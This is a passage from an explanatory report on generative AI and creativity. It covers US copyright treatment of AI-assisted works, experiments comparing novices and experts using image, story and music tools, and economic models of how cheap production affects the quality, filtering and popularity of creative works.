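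The Office compares repeated prompting to rolling the dice again, and it gives no credit for time or effort. It takes the same view of picking one output from many. Some commenters compared this to a painter dabbing at a canvas until it looks right. The Office replied that Jackson Pollock chose the colors, the layers and the movements of his own body, even though he did not control where every drop landed.

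People can still own a good deal in a work made with AI:

- **Their own material, where it shows in the result.** The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a masked face with roses and had a tool render it realistically. The Office registered the parts of the drawing that remained visible.
- **Selection and arrangement.** Kashtanova's comic *Zarya of the Dawn* earned protection for its text and for the choice and layout of its pictures, but not for the Midjourney pictures themselves.
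- **Creative changes to an output.** The Office judges these, including edits to selected regions, case by case.

A tool that only transforms a person's performance does not affect protection either. After a stroke left the country singer Randy Travis with little speech, another singer recorded a new song and a purpose-built AI model converted the recording into Travis's voice. The Office registered the resulting recording. The altered voices in Neural Viz seem similar.

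The Office said it might reconsider if prompts came to give users enough control. It also declined to recommend a new legal right for AI-generated material, partly because a flood of such works could make inspiring ones harder to find. Still, by April 2026 it had issued more than 6,000 registrations for works containing AI-generated material, up from hundreds when it published its conclusions, according to *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works* (Schliep, 2026).

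By late May 2026, no US court had ruled on whether prompting can make someone an author. On March 2, the Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal of Stephen Thaler, who had sought copyright for a picture that he said a machine had made on its own (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). Thaler had named the machine as the sole author, according to *Thaler v. Perlmutter Further Confirms Human Authorship Required for Copyright*, so the courts did not have to decide whether people who prompt are authors.

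Allen's case raises that question directly. In 2023 the Office refused to register his picture because he would not exclude the parts Midjourney had made, and he sued. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* records that he compared his use of AI to using a camera, and that in January 2026 the Office asked the judge to uphold its refusal. The case was still pending in Colorado on May 28, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026).

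Other countries may be more generous. Under Japan's guidelines, officials consider how detailed the prompts were, how many attempts the user made and how the user chose among them. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that a man was the author of a picture he had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, because his prompts and settings reflected his own choices.

### A song with human words and a generated recording

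Under the Office's principles, Jones owns her lyrics, as she would own any poem. They can still be heard when the generated voice sings them, so anyone who copied the whole recording without permission would be copying her words. The tune, voice and accompaniment have no US copyright if she got them by prompting alone, however many versions she tried. A rival could therefore take the melody, write new words and release the result.

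Jones probably could not fill that gap by claiming the combination of words and music as an arrangement, because the Copyright Office generally regards two or three elements as too few. Choosing and ordering the songs on an album has a better chance of qualifying. Singing a part herself, or cutting and rebuilding the recording as Sturm did, would add something of her own. According to Songfacts, her record contract let her keep the rights to her lyrics, the part of the songs that American law most clearly protects.

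### What a person gains by taking part

Someone can benefit from making a song without being its author. Parents who use Suno to make lullabies for their children can benefit without copyright or critics' approval. Conversely, a composer of advertising jingles may hold full copyright and get little from the work except a fee.

Chiang told the Princeton interviewers that for students, using ChatGPT to write an essay is "like bringing a forklift into the weight room", because the point of the exercise is the effort. He is right when the purpose is training. A parent who wants a birthday song by Saturday is not training, so generating one is fine. The difficulty is with beginners who want to become musicians and may not notice that generating songs has replaced their practice.

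Sturm asks himself whether he has grown as an artist by using Suno. He takes the question from Maya Ackerman, a professor who warned in a 2024 talk that a tool may be harming artists who do not grow by using it. He did grow, as he had paid little attention to lyrics before Suno, and nearly all his music since then has included a voice. He also took up sampling and video because he had to find something to add to recordings that already sounded finished. But he worries about coming to rely on the tools and missing the chance to develop his craft. Most of what he gained came from working on the recordings after the software had finished, using skills a newcomer would not have.

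## Controlled experiments: how far the tools replace skill

Case reports cannot show how much a tool contributed, because nobody can compare Telisha Jones's songs with those she would have made without Suno. Experimenters can make such comparisons by giving a tool to some people and not others, or by giving the same tool to people with different levels of skill.

Most of these experiments test two predictions. Skill levelling means novices gain most from a tool and close in on the experts. Skill complementarity means experts gain most, because they know what to ask for and notice what is wrong with the result. Suppose judges score novices at 3 out of 10 and illustrators at 8 when both draw by hand. If a tool lifts novices to 7 and illustrators to 9, it has levelled skill, even though the illustrators are still ahead. If it lifts novices to 4 and illustrators to 10, it has complemented skill.

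Measuring how far a tool replaces skill requires four scores, for novices and experts each with and without the tool. Several of the experiments provide only two, so the same result can be read in opposite ways. *Artly* (2026), a study of AI feedback for digital artists, summarizes earlier work as showing that novices often gain more in speed and quality, but that in many cases experts still produce better work.

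### Fifty artists and one image generator

*Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 professional artists, who had an average of 22 years in visual art, with 49 laypeople from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Nearly all the artists had a master's degree or doctorate, so the researchers matched the laypeople for education and for whether English was their first language. Otherwise a better prompt might only have reflected better schooling or better English.

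All participants did eight rounds with the same image generator, Stable Diffusion XL Turbo. In the first four, they saw a picture and wrote a prompt to reproduce it as closely as they could. In the other four, they had to produce a picture as different as possible from the one on the screen, but their prompt had to start with the opening words of the original's prompt, for example a phrase about a photo of a gray Mini Cooper. They had two minutes to write each prompt, with a limit of 30 words. The generator returned four versions, and they had 30 seconds to pick one.

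The researchers compared the pictures using software instead of a jury. They used CLIP, a neural network that turns a picture into an embedding, which is a list of several hundred numbers describing its content and look. Pictures that resemble each other get similar lists. The software measured how similar two lists were with a score called cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical lists. A high score was good in the copying task and bad in the creative one.

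Artists did better at both copying and the creative task. Their copies scored about 0.90 for similarity to the original, and laypeople's scored 0.03 lower (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.04). In the creative task, laypeople stayed 0.02 closer to the original than artists did (interval 0.002 to 0.04). Being an artist accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in copying scores and 1 percent in creative scores. Two pictures the generator made from the same prompt in the copying task typically scored 0.93 against each other, so chance alone made pictures differ a good deal.

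Eisenmann and colleagues take the result as proof that artistic skill carries over to prompting, and argue that any gap is impressive after an idea has passed through 30 words, a generator and an embedding. That seems fair. The artists also had more practice with AI, but prior experience was not reliably linked to the scores. Longer prompts and prompts that specified a style scored higher, and artists named a style more often. Motivation may also have contributed, since 22 percent of the artists turned down the €3.75 fee and took part out of interest.

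The result is still consistent with the tool narrowing the gap between artists and novices. Two decades of practice normally give an artist a very large advantage over someone who has never learned to draw, but in this experiment the advantage was 0.03. The tool probably removed most of the gap, but the experiment did not measure the original gap because nobody drew by hand. It has scores for both groups with the tool and for neither group without it.

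Artists were also not detectably better than laypeople at picking the best of the four versions (p = 0.71). This doesn't show that taste is unimportant, because the four versions were so alike that there was little to choose between. By contrast, someone picking a song from twenty attempts has real differences to hear.

The researchers also gave the tasks to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that can interpret pictures. It wrote prompts for the same generator under the same word limit. Its copies were about as close to the originals as the artists' were, and in the creative task its pictures were 0.05 further from the original than the artists' average. People still produced the best single result in each task. GPT-4o's pictures varied less than an individual artist's did.

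So a layperson could perhaps close the remaining gap by asking a chatbot to write the prompt, provided the chatbot has enough information about what the person wants. GPT-4o had it here because the researchers showed it the picture and stated the goal.

### When the tool supplies the idea

An older experiment did compare people with and without AI. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people in the UK to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults. About a third worked alone. Another third could ask GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for one three-sentence story idea, and the rest could ask for up to five ideas. Writers could read the ideas but not paste them. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had been offered AI.

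Before writing, participants took a short test in which they listed ten words as different from one another as possible. Software scored how far apart the words were in meaning, and Doshi and Hauser used the score as a measure of each person's creativity.

Stories by writers with access to five AI-generated ideas scored 8.1 percent higher for novelty than stories written alone, and 9.0 percent higher for usefulness, meaning suitability for the audience and promise as a publishable book. Low scorers on the word test gained most. With five ideas, their stories scored 10.7 percent higher for novelty and up to 26.6 percent higher for how well written they were. High scorers gained almost nothing, and the two groups ended up level. Doshi and Hauser found no sign that AI ideas took anyone beyond what the most creative writers managed by themselves.

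In this experiment the software supplied the ideas and people did the writing, which is the reverse of how Jones worked. The experiment therefore shows that a tool can stand in for inspiration among ordinary adults, but not that it can stand in for the ability to write, which limits its relevance to the question of access. None of the participants took part as a professional writer.

The writers were also poor judges of their own work. Outside readers preferred the AI-assisted stories, but writers with AI ideas rated their stories no higher than writers without them rated theirs. Writers who thought poorly of their stories were no more likely than others to ask for an idea, so the people who stand to gain most from a tool may not realize it.

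### The pooled evidence

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. It reports effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in units of the spread within them, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. People with AI help produced more creative work than people without it (g = 0.27). Laypeople gained 0.65, while participants from universities and from business gained nothing measurable.

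That pattern looks like levelling again, and Holzner and colleagues describe it as laypeople benefiting where experts do not. But their "academia" group includes many students, who are not experts in writing short stories or in thinking of unusual uses for a brick, a standard creativity test. Results also varied greatly between studies, and removing any one of certain studies made the overall gain statistically indistinguishable from zero. The type of task mattered at least as much as the type of person. The gain was 0.74 for inventing products and 0.05 for creative writing, and the interval for writing was wide enough to include a moderate gain or a moderate loss.

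Newer experiments outside the arts also disagree. In the randomized experiment in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), AI raised everyone's performance and helped less-educated participants more. But participants who relied heavily on AI did much better on a follow-up only if they had also engaged closely with the first task. AI can therefore narrow the gap in people's output without narrowing the gap in their skills, which fits Ted Chiang's comparison of using AI to bringing a forklift to the gym. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) argues that AI complements skill, and that the people who benefit are those who are competent at working with it. Its experiment also found that brief training reduced the differences between users without lowering the average. If so, working with AI may be easier to teach than drawing.

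### Why copying favors the novice

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, tested what happens when the tool improves. They had 1,893 people try to copy a picture with either the image generator DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3, and participants didn't know which they were using. Each person made at least ten attempts, and the best fifth received a bonus.

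Their reasoning can be written as a formula in which quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals 1 − e^(−θsx), where θ is the tool's capacity, s the user's skill and x the effort put into prompts. If k is the smallest gain in quality that the user considers worth another unit of effort, the user stops at a quality of 1 − k/(θs). With k at 0.1 and a tool of capacity 0.5, a user of skill 0.5 reaches 0.6 and a user of skill 1 reaches 0.8. When the tool's capacity doubles to 1, they reach 0.8 and 0.9, which halves the gap.

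In this formula, the gap between novices and experts narrows because a perfect copy scores 1, so an expert who is already close has little left to gain. Making a song has no such ceiling. If quality were simply capacity times skill, the same upgrade would double the gap, from 0.25 to 0.5. The formula describes copying reasonably well, but it is doubtful that it describes art. Experimenters like copying tasks because the answers are easy to mark.

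The results matched the main prediction. DALL-E 3 users produced closer copies than DALL-E 2 users, by an average of 0.0164 in cosine similarity, and weaker performers gained more than stronger ones. To find the source of the gain, the researchers reran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3. About half the improvement came from the better model, and the other half came from people writing different prompts, which were 24 percent longer and more often built on the previous attempt. People of all skill levels adapted by trial and error within a single session.

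The researchers then ran the reverse test, giving DALL-E 2 the prompts that DALL-E 3 users had written. These did no better than the prompts from DALL-E 2's own users. Knowing what to ask for helps only if the tool can act on it, so a weak tool can also narrow the gap in results between skilled and unskilled users.

A third group used DALL-E 3 with its normal setting, in which GPT-4 rewrites each prompt and adds detail without telling the user. This removed 58 percent of the gain from the better model. GPT-4o succeeded in the artists' experiment, but it had seen the target picture, while the rewriting software had only the user's words and guessed the rest. Automatic elaboration like Suno's suits someone with a vague idea better than someone who wants something specific.

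### Buildings, lyrics and video

In *Generative AI–Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 36 students sketched a laboratory building without help and then revised their sketches. For the revision, half could generate images with DALL-E 3 and half could browse photographs of real buildings on the website ArchDaily. Eight judges found no overall difference between the two groups' designs. Novices seemed to do better with AI (p = 0.046), but the groups were tiny and the judges' ratings unreliable, and the researchers call the finding exploratory. The AI group's confidence in their own general creativity fell relative to the other group's.

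Most experiments compare AI with no help at all, which makes AI look good because almost any help is better than none. But beginners can already look at other people's buildings, listen to records and watch tutorials. The image generator was little more help than a good library of examples.

The evidence on music is thin. *CoLyricist* (2026) had novices and experienced lyricists use an AI tool for writing lyrics to a melody, and two musical experts scored the results. The two groups' lyrics were broadly comparable in quality and did not differ significantly in how well they fitted the melody (p = 0.94). This is consistent with the tool closing the skill gap, but the two judges' scores agreed only moderately (correlation 0.44), and noisy scores can hide a real difference. The writers were also short of time, which may have held back the experienced lyricists more, since they know better how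 to use extra time.

Meier, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *The Creative Musical Achievement of AI Systems Compared to Music Students*, found that listeners much preferred melodies continued by students to ones continued by three language models, including GPT-4. But the language models had to write the notes as computer code, and the researchers left out Suno and Udio because those tools could not be given the task in that form. Blind listening tests of finished songs, covered with the evidence on audiences, had different results.

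For video, *A Text-Native Interface for Generative Video Authoring* (2026) describes a small user study of Doki, a tool in which people make a video by writing a text document. Four participants said they would never have made a video story without it. Professional editors found their expertise hard to transfer, and one said the output had a "clearly AI feeling". Yet people with professional or semi-professional backgrounds were better at structuring a story and turning it into shots that fit together. So, as with Neural Viz, the tool reduced the advantage of editing expertise but left storytelling skill as valuable as before.

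Much of the disagreement between experiments comes from lumping these parts together as "skill". Novices catch up when the tool does the part that an expert is good at and offers no way to do it better by hand, but experts keep their lead when the user still has to decide what to make, in what order, and whether it is finished. Results also depend on how each experiment defines an expert. Participants count as skilled in one experiment for 22 years of exhibiting art, in another for a college education, and in a third for naming ten unrelated words.

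### Better stories that are more alike

Doshi and Hauser's second finding, cited as often as their first, is that AI ideas made stories more alike. They used text embeddings to compare each story with the average of the others in its group. On a 100-point scale, stories by writers who could see one AI idea were 0.87 points closer to the average than stories written without AI, and stories by writers who could see five were 0.72 points closer. Stories written without AI spanned a range of only 8.1 points, so these shifts equal 10.7 and 8.9 percent of that range. Later papers have wrongly quoted those percentages as though similarity itself rose by a tenth.

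They call the result a social dilemma. Each writer does better by taking an idea from the AI, but if all writers do, the stories become less varied as a whole. A reader benefits from any one of these stories but may begin to notice the same plot after reading fifty.

Other researchers have found the same thing in other kinds of writing. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reviews several such studies. In one, ideas people produced with ChatGPT were more alike than ideas from people working alone. In another, each human essay added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as a GPT-4 essay did. In the pooled data, Holzner and colleagues put the loss of diversity at 0.86, a large effect and three times the size of the gain in creativity. But that estimate is based on six results from four studies, and two of the six come from Doshi and Hauser's experiment.

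The similarity among AI-assisted stories may come from the experiment's design. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, pointed out that Doshi and Hauser's software sent GPT-4 the same request for everyone writing on a given topic. They ran one of those requests 30 times, and the plots scored 91 out of 100 for similarity. Then they invented ten characters for the software to play, such as Carlos from the Caribbean, who loves comedy and gadgets. Plots from different characters scored 83. People who could use these plots wrote stories as varied as those of people without AI.

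Users can therefore get variety if they arrange for it, but the software offers little unprompted. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten language models with stories that people had posted online in response to the same prompts. The AI stories were consistently more alike, and the most advanced models especially converged on a generic average story. Telling a model what to avoid or increasing the randomness of its output hardly helped. Wan and Kalman's characters may have worked because they changed the request itself. A user with an unusual idea also changes the request, unlike one who types a few words and accepts the result.

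Repetition can also change how varied the work is. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), networks of people, of AI models, or of both produced stories over many rounds. The AI-only networks began with the most varied stories, but their stories grew steadily more alike. The mixed networks began at about the human level and ended up the most varied. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) criticizes earlier experiments for trying only a few fixed set-ups, which can show that diversity sometimes falls but not when it will. The criticism is justified, because a single session with one model and one request is close to the worst case for diversity.

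In the creative task of the artists' experiment, laypeople's pictures were more alike as a group than the artists' were, even though everyone used the same generator. If that holds more widely, the newcomers these tools bring in will add less variety per person than trained artists using the same software.

### What a short session can measure

Distance scores measure resemblance, so in the creative task a dull picture of something unrelated to a Mini Cooper scores higher than a wonderful picture of one. Eisenmann and colleagues checked that participants could not do well by typing random words, but that rules out only the crudest way to game the score. The results for the copying task are more reliable, since Jahani and colleagues got the same results from a second measure that tracks human judgments of similarity more closely.

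Machine ratings of creativity can be badly wrong. In *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity*, Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 simple drawings, some made by hand by artists and non-artists and some by an image generator. They had 255 people rate the drawings without knowing where they came from. The artists' drawings scored clearly highest. Non-artists' drawings came next, level with the generator's when its prompt included an idea from a human participant. The generator's drawings without such an idea scored lowest. When GPT-4o rated the same drawings, it scored the AI drawings that used a human idea as highly as the artists', whereas the human raters had scored them clearly lower.

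These experiments also used older tools. DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion XL Turbo and GPT-4 are all well behind current software, and Rondini's raters saw a human lead over only one generator, which was imitating pencil drawings. Better models should help novices most when they have a specific target to match, as the formula for copying predicts.

Better controls could instead make skill matter more. The artists had 30 words, two minutes and no way to change part of a picture, and the people copying images with DALL-E used a system that generated each attempt without reference to the previous ones. An artist who could have kept the car and redone only the light, as Midjourney's editing tools now allow, would have had more use for 22 years of training. A session of about 18 minutes also gives laypeople no time to improve. After a year of daily use, some of them might have learned to see what the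 artists saw, though others might not have improved.

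## What economic theory predicts when making things gets cheap

Experiments measure how a tool affects one person's story or picture, but when millions of people use the tools, the number of works changes along with their quality, and audiences have to cope with both. Economists were studying this problem before generative AI, because digital recording and e-books had already made it much cheaper to release a song or a novel. They mostly concluded that audiences gained. Their reasoning starts from the fact that people in the creative industries are bad at predicting which works will succeed.

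### "Nobody knows"

The Harvard economist Richard Caves called this the "nobody knows" property, after the screenwriter William Goldman's remark that in Hollywood "nobody knows anything". As Caves (2006) describes it in *Organization of Arts and Entertainment Industries*, buyers' response to a creative work stays highly uncertain until they have the finished work in front of them, and by then its makers have spent money they can't get back. Harvard Magazine's *Film Flopology* gives the example of *Beloved*, a 1998 Disney film starring Oprah Winfrey and based on a Pulitzer Prize-winning novel. Disney spent an estimated $80 million on making and promoting the film, which had taken $21.2 million three weeks after it opened.

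Caves points out that studios and publishers still spend heavily on forecasting, because a small improvement in telling good projects from bad ones is worth a lot. They also act as gatekeepers, turning away most aspiring artists because far more people want to be artists than these companies can use. With forecasts this poor, they must sometimes reject work that people would have loved, and nobody learns which works those were because they never come out.

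### More attempts, more hits

Suppose a record label has to spend $1,800 to release a song, and it releases every song that it expects to earn more than that. The cost then falls to $19. If the label could predict earnings perfectly, every additional song would earn between $19 and $1,800, because the label would already have released any song that earned more. Listeners would get many minor songs and no new hits. But if the label predicts badly, some songs that it expected to earn $500 will earn $50,000, and it now releases them because the cost is lower. *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2018) compares releasing more songs under this uncertainty to taking more draws from an urn. The two costs are roughly the paper's estimates of how far the cost of a release must have fallen to explain why the number of new music products in the United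 States tripled between 2000 and 2008.

Aguiar and Waldfogel measured the effect with sales records for digital tracks in 17 countries. To estimate which new songs would have come out if costs had stayed high, they predicted how well each song released in 2011 would sell in the United States, using information such as the artist's earlier sales, the genre and the record label. These predictions accounted for about a third of the variation in sales. They calculated that removing the two-thirds of new songs with the weakest predictions, about 90,000 songs, would have reduced consumer surplus by $10.09 million. Removing the two-thirds that actually sold worst, as a label with perfect foresight would have done, would have reduced it by only $0.51 million. The additional songs were therefore almost 20 times as valuable as they would have been if labels could predict sales perfectly.

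That factor of 20 depends on how much the labels knew. The labels had heard the songs, while the economists had only facts about them. When the economists artificially improved their forecast, so that it accounted for 43 percent of the variation instead of 32, the ratio dropped to under 8. The $10 million gain is also small compared with the roughly $7 billion Americans spent on recorded music in 2011. Counting songs that digitization had made possible in earlier years brings the gain to about $43 million. New songs add little because they compete with more than two million others, many of which are nearly as good.

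The argument also requires listeners to find the new hits. Aguiar and Waldfogel point to their earlier finding that independent labels and new artists account for a growing share of best-selling music, which could not have happened if the extra releases had simply overwhelmed people. In *Digitization and the Quality of New Media Products*, Waldfogel suggests that online radio and online music reviewers helped by giving new music a route to listeners besides airplay on traditional radio.

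The same happened with books a few years later, after Amazon launched its Kindle e-reader in 2007 and let authors sell directly to readers. *Storming the gatekeepers* (Waldfogel and Reimers, 2015) found that self-published titles first appeared on bestseller lists in 2011. By 2013 they made up a tenth of bestseller listings and of estimated sales, and almost a third in romantic fiction. An earlier draft (Waldfogel and Reimers, 2012) notes that the *Fifty Shades* series, among the best-selling books of 2012, was originally self-published.

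This is better evidence than the music study in one respect, because the economists didn't have to predict which books publishers would have rejected. They counted self-published books as the ones that would not otherwise have reached readers. That is roughly right, though a few of the writers had previously published with traditional houses. The economists' sales figures are less certain, since they had to infer e-book sales from positions on bestseller lists. Their estimate that consumers gained $2–3 billion a year is sometimes quoted in favor of self-publishing, but it measures the benefit of lower book prices and doesn't include any benefit from the new titles.

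Professional critics could not have reviewed all these books. In 2010, traditional outlets published about 50,000 reviews while publishers and authors released roughly 200,000 books, and many of the reviews covered the same titles. Readers did much of the reviewing instead. By 2012 the website Goodreads had ten million reviews covering 700,000 titles. Reimers and Waldfogel (2019), in *Digitization and Product Discovery*, describe the same shift on Amazon, where star ratings give shoppers information on all products, including those no newspaper would review.

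Even after distribution became cheap, a person still had to write the book. In estimating how long a new title takes to write, Waldfogel and Reimers allowed six months of full-time work, because Stephen King writes about two novels a year. Anyone who spends that long on a novel presumably has some reason to think it worth reading, so the time required did some of the sorting before any reader saw the book. Generative AI tools remove that requirement. A service called Book Auto AI now advertises a finished book in under 30 minutes.

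### When the newcomers' work is worse

Generative AI can increase the number of new works and also change how their quality is distributed. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) model the quality of new works as a bell curve, described by the number of works, their average quality and its spread. By quality they mean only how much people want a work. They then consider what happens if the number of works rises, the average quality falls, or both.

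| What changes | Average quality | Quality at a given percentile | Rank quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| More works of equal quality | Same | Same | Rises |
| Same number of works, lower average | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| More works, lower average | Falls | Falls | Can rise or fall |

Percentile and rank are easy to confuse. The work at the 90th percentile is the 100th best of 1,000 works but the 200th best of 2,000. If the additional works are as good as the old ones, the 100th best of the 2,000 must be better than the 100th best of the 1,000, although the typical work has not improved.

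The last row of the table, where the number of works rises and their average quality falls, is the most likely outcome for generative AI. Suppose there are 1,000 works whose quality averages 0, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1, and a work is good if it scores above 2. About 23 works qualify. The tools then bring in 2,000 more works with the same spread but an average of −1. To be good, one of these has to be three standard deviations above their average, and only about one in 740 is. The new works therefore add about three good ones, which raises the total to about 25, but the share of good works drops from 2.3 percent to 0.85 percent.

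The newcomers add far more at the middle of the range than at the top:

| Works scoring above | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 817 | 63% |
| 1 | 159 | 204 | 29% |
| 2 | 23 | 25 | 12% |
| 3 | 1.35 | 1.41 | 5% |

The score at the 90th percentile fell from 1.28 to 0.76, while the score of the 100th best work rose from 1.28 to 1.39. The score at a given rank can't fall here, because all the original works are still available and a bad new work can't push a better one down the ranking. It could fall only if some of the original works disappeared or got worse.

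The spread of quality matters as much as the average. If the newcomers' works still averaged −1 but had a standard deviation of 1.5, they would add 45 good works instead of three. If the standard deviation were 0.5, they would add none. The finding that AI ideas make stories more alike therefore suggests that the tools may produce fewer hits, because even thousands of competent but similar stories are unlikely to include a great one.

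Reimers and Waldfogel convert quality into value for audiences with a standard formula, in which consumer surplus is proportional to ln(1 + Σe^δ), where δ is the quality of each work and the sum covers all works. The exponential gives good works much more weight than poor ones, and the logarithm makes each addition count for less as the total grows. The formula gives 7.4 for the original 1,000 works. Adding 2,000 equally good works would raise that to 8.5, and replacing the original works with 1,000 works of average quality −1 would cut it to 6.4. The mixture in the example gives 8.0, so audiences gain a little when supply triples. Reimers and Waldfogel later found a similar pattern for books on Amazon, where AI-containing books raised surplus only modestly.

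In this formula, though, every additional work raises surplus, however bad it is. The formula assumes that people look through everything on offer without effort and pick what they like best. It can't show that a flood of poor work does harm, only that it does little good, because it leaves out the effort of searching that critics complain about.

### A filter that makes mistakes

Suppose an editor or a recommendation system screens every work before the audience sees it, passing 90 percent of the good works and 5 percent of the rest. With the original 1,000 works, it passes about 20 good ones and 49 others, so about 30 percent of what it passes is good. With 3,000 works, it passes 23 good ones and 149 others, and the good share drops to about 13 percent.

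Supporters and critics can both cite this result. More good works exist than before, and more of them pass the filter. But someone with time for 69 of the works that pass used to find 20 good ones and now finds nine. That person is worse off, even though no works have been taken away and the filter is as accurate as before.

The damage comes almost entirely from the bad works that get through. If the filter caught every good work instead of 90 percent of them, the good share of its selection would rise only from 13 to about 15 percent. To get back to 30 percent, it would have to pass fewer than 2 percent of the bad works, well under half its current rate. The same filter's selection would also be 30 percent good if the newcomers' works were as good on average as the original ones, because there would then be 68 good works. The dispute about the content glut is therefore largely about how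 good the newcomers' work is and how often filters pass bad work, two numbers that people rarely discuss.

The tools can also make filters worse. Editors have long treated fluent writing as a quick sign that an author has taken trouble. Kusumegi et al. (2026) examined 2.1 million scientific preprints, papers posted before formal review, and found that language models had reversed the old link between complex writing and good research. Scientists who adopted the models also produced between 24 and 89 percent more papers, depending on their field and background. This evidence comes from science, but people who read fiction submissions for magazines rely on the same kind of shortcut. If the filter in the example began passing 10 percent of bad works instead of 5, only about 7 percent of its selection would be good.

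A pass-or-fail filter is a crude model of curation. A filter that could rank works accurately would let people with time for 69 works see the best 69, which would be slightly better after the newcomers arrived than before. Charts and recommendation lists do rank works, but largely by popularity, which has its own problems.

### Limited attention, dilution and crowding out

People have only so many hours for music and films. If the number of works triples and those hours stay the same, the average work gets a third of the attention it had. The loss is uneven because most new works attract almost nobody, but many mediocre works can together draw a large share of use. In Reimers and Waldfogel's formula, people use each work in proportion to e^δ, so the 2,000 newcomers in the example would take about 42 percent of all use, although they made only about a tenth of the good works. The makers of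 the original 1,000 would lose more than two-fifths of their use, while audiences would benefit slightly. Real losses may well be smaller, because the formula assumes people see every work. Still, the example shows that Mikey Shulman's prediction that each piece of content will lose value while music as a whole becomes more valuable to society is at least internally consistent.

In most trades, falling earnings would drive some sellers out until earnings recovered. Caves argues that this works badly in the arts because artists want to do the work for its own sake, which he calls "art for art's sake", and so accept less than they could earn elsewhere. He also thinks students are badly placed to judge their chances, because teachers have to keep them motivated through years of practice and gain nothing by mentioning how few succeed. Someone who makes songs on a phone for fun has even less reason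 to stop when the songs earn nothing. Low earnings are therefore unlikely to shrink the glut.

People who need the money are the most likely to leave. In the example, newcomers add only 2.7 good works, so losing 12 percent of the original works, good and bad alike, would erase the gain. Fewer departures would erase it if the better makers left first. Those who stay might also put in less effort. Reimers and Waldfogel cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which established creators sacrificed quality when they faced competition from AI. Evidence on crowding out differs between markets. Reimers and Waldfogel found that AI had not displaced established book authors, while Goldberg and Lam found that it sharply displaced pictures made without AI on a stock-image site.

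Several recent theory papers that include search costs or poor sorting in their models reach gloomier conclusions. In *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026), a buyer's benefit from a work is its quality, weighted by how much that buyer cares about quality, minus its price and a penalty for noise. The penalty grows with the amount of AI content on the market and applies to everyone, including people who never use AI content. Cheaper AI production helps buyers by lowering prices but hurts them by increasing noise. If buyers are sensitive enough to noise, some of those who care most about quality stop buying human-made work, and their loss outweighs what others gain from cheap content, leaving society worse off. This result holds only above a certain level of sensitivity, and only data can show whether real buyers reach it.

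*The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) focuses on producers and assumes that AI replaces labor in making low-quality content but only assists it in making high-quality content. Low-quality work then becomes much cheaper to make while high-quality work stays expensive, so producers shift toward low-quality work. Neural Viz fits the assumption, since its maker still had to write and act. The experiments in which novices gained most from AI fit it less well, because they suggest that the tools also make passable work cheaper to produce, and passable work is what many people want most of the time. If later tools can do what a skilled person does, the assumption will fail, and the prediction that the mix of content must get worse will no longer follow.

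The papers so far treat the audience's habits as fixed. *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (2026) lets audiences change how choosy they are while producers change whether they make an effort. When good work is hard to tell from bad, being choosy isn't worth the trouble, so audiences stop choosing carefully. Producers who make an effort then get no reward for it and stop, which gives audiences even less reason to be choosy. This collapse can happen even when there is plenty of good work at the start. Making good work easier to recognize, through easier searching or a wider gap between good and bad, prevents the collapse as long as effort is still rewarded. Tools that give careless work a professional finish narrow the visible gap, so in this model they could do damage even if they added no works. The model has not yet been tested on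 data from real platforms.

### When popularity feeds on itself

People who can't look through everything often look at what others have chosen. In 2006 Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested how this affects a music market in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They set up a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 unknown songs by unknown bands. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the others into eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world, so the researchers could compare eight runs of the same market.

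In every world where people could see the download counts, popular songs became more popular and unpopular ones less popular than in the group that chose independently. Different songs also did well in different worlds. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, where the site listed songs in order of popularity instead of in a randomly arranged grid. The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

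Salganik and colleagues suggest that experts fail to predict success because it depends partly on which works happen to get ahead early, which experts can't learn by listening. This somewhat weakens the argument for more attempts. Aguiar and Waldfogel infer how good a song is from how well it sold. If an obscure song became a hit partly because others had already bought it, then without that song another might have become the hit and pleased listeners almost as much. Releasing more songs helps when it is hard to predict how good each one will be, but it mostly changes which song becomes the hit when the uncertainty comes from how buyers influence each other.

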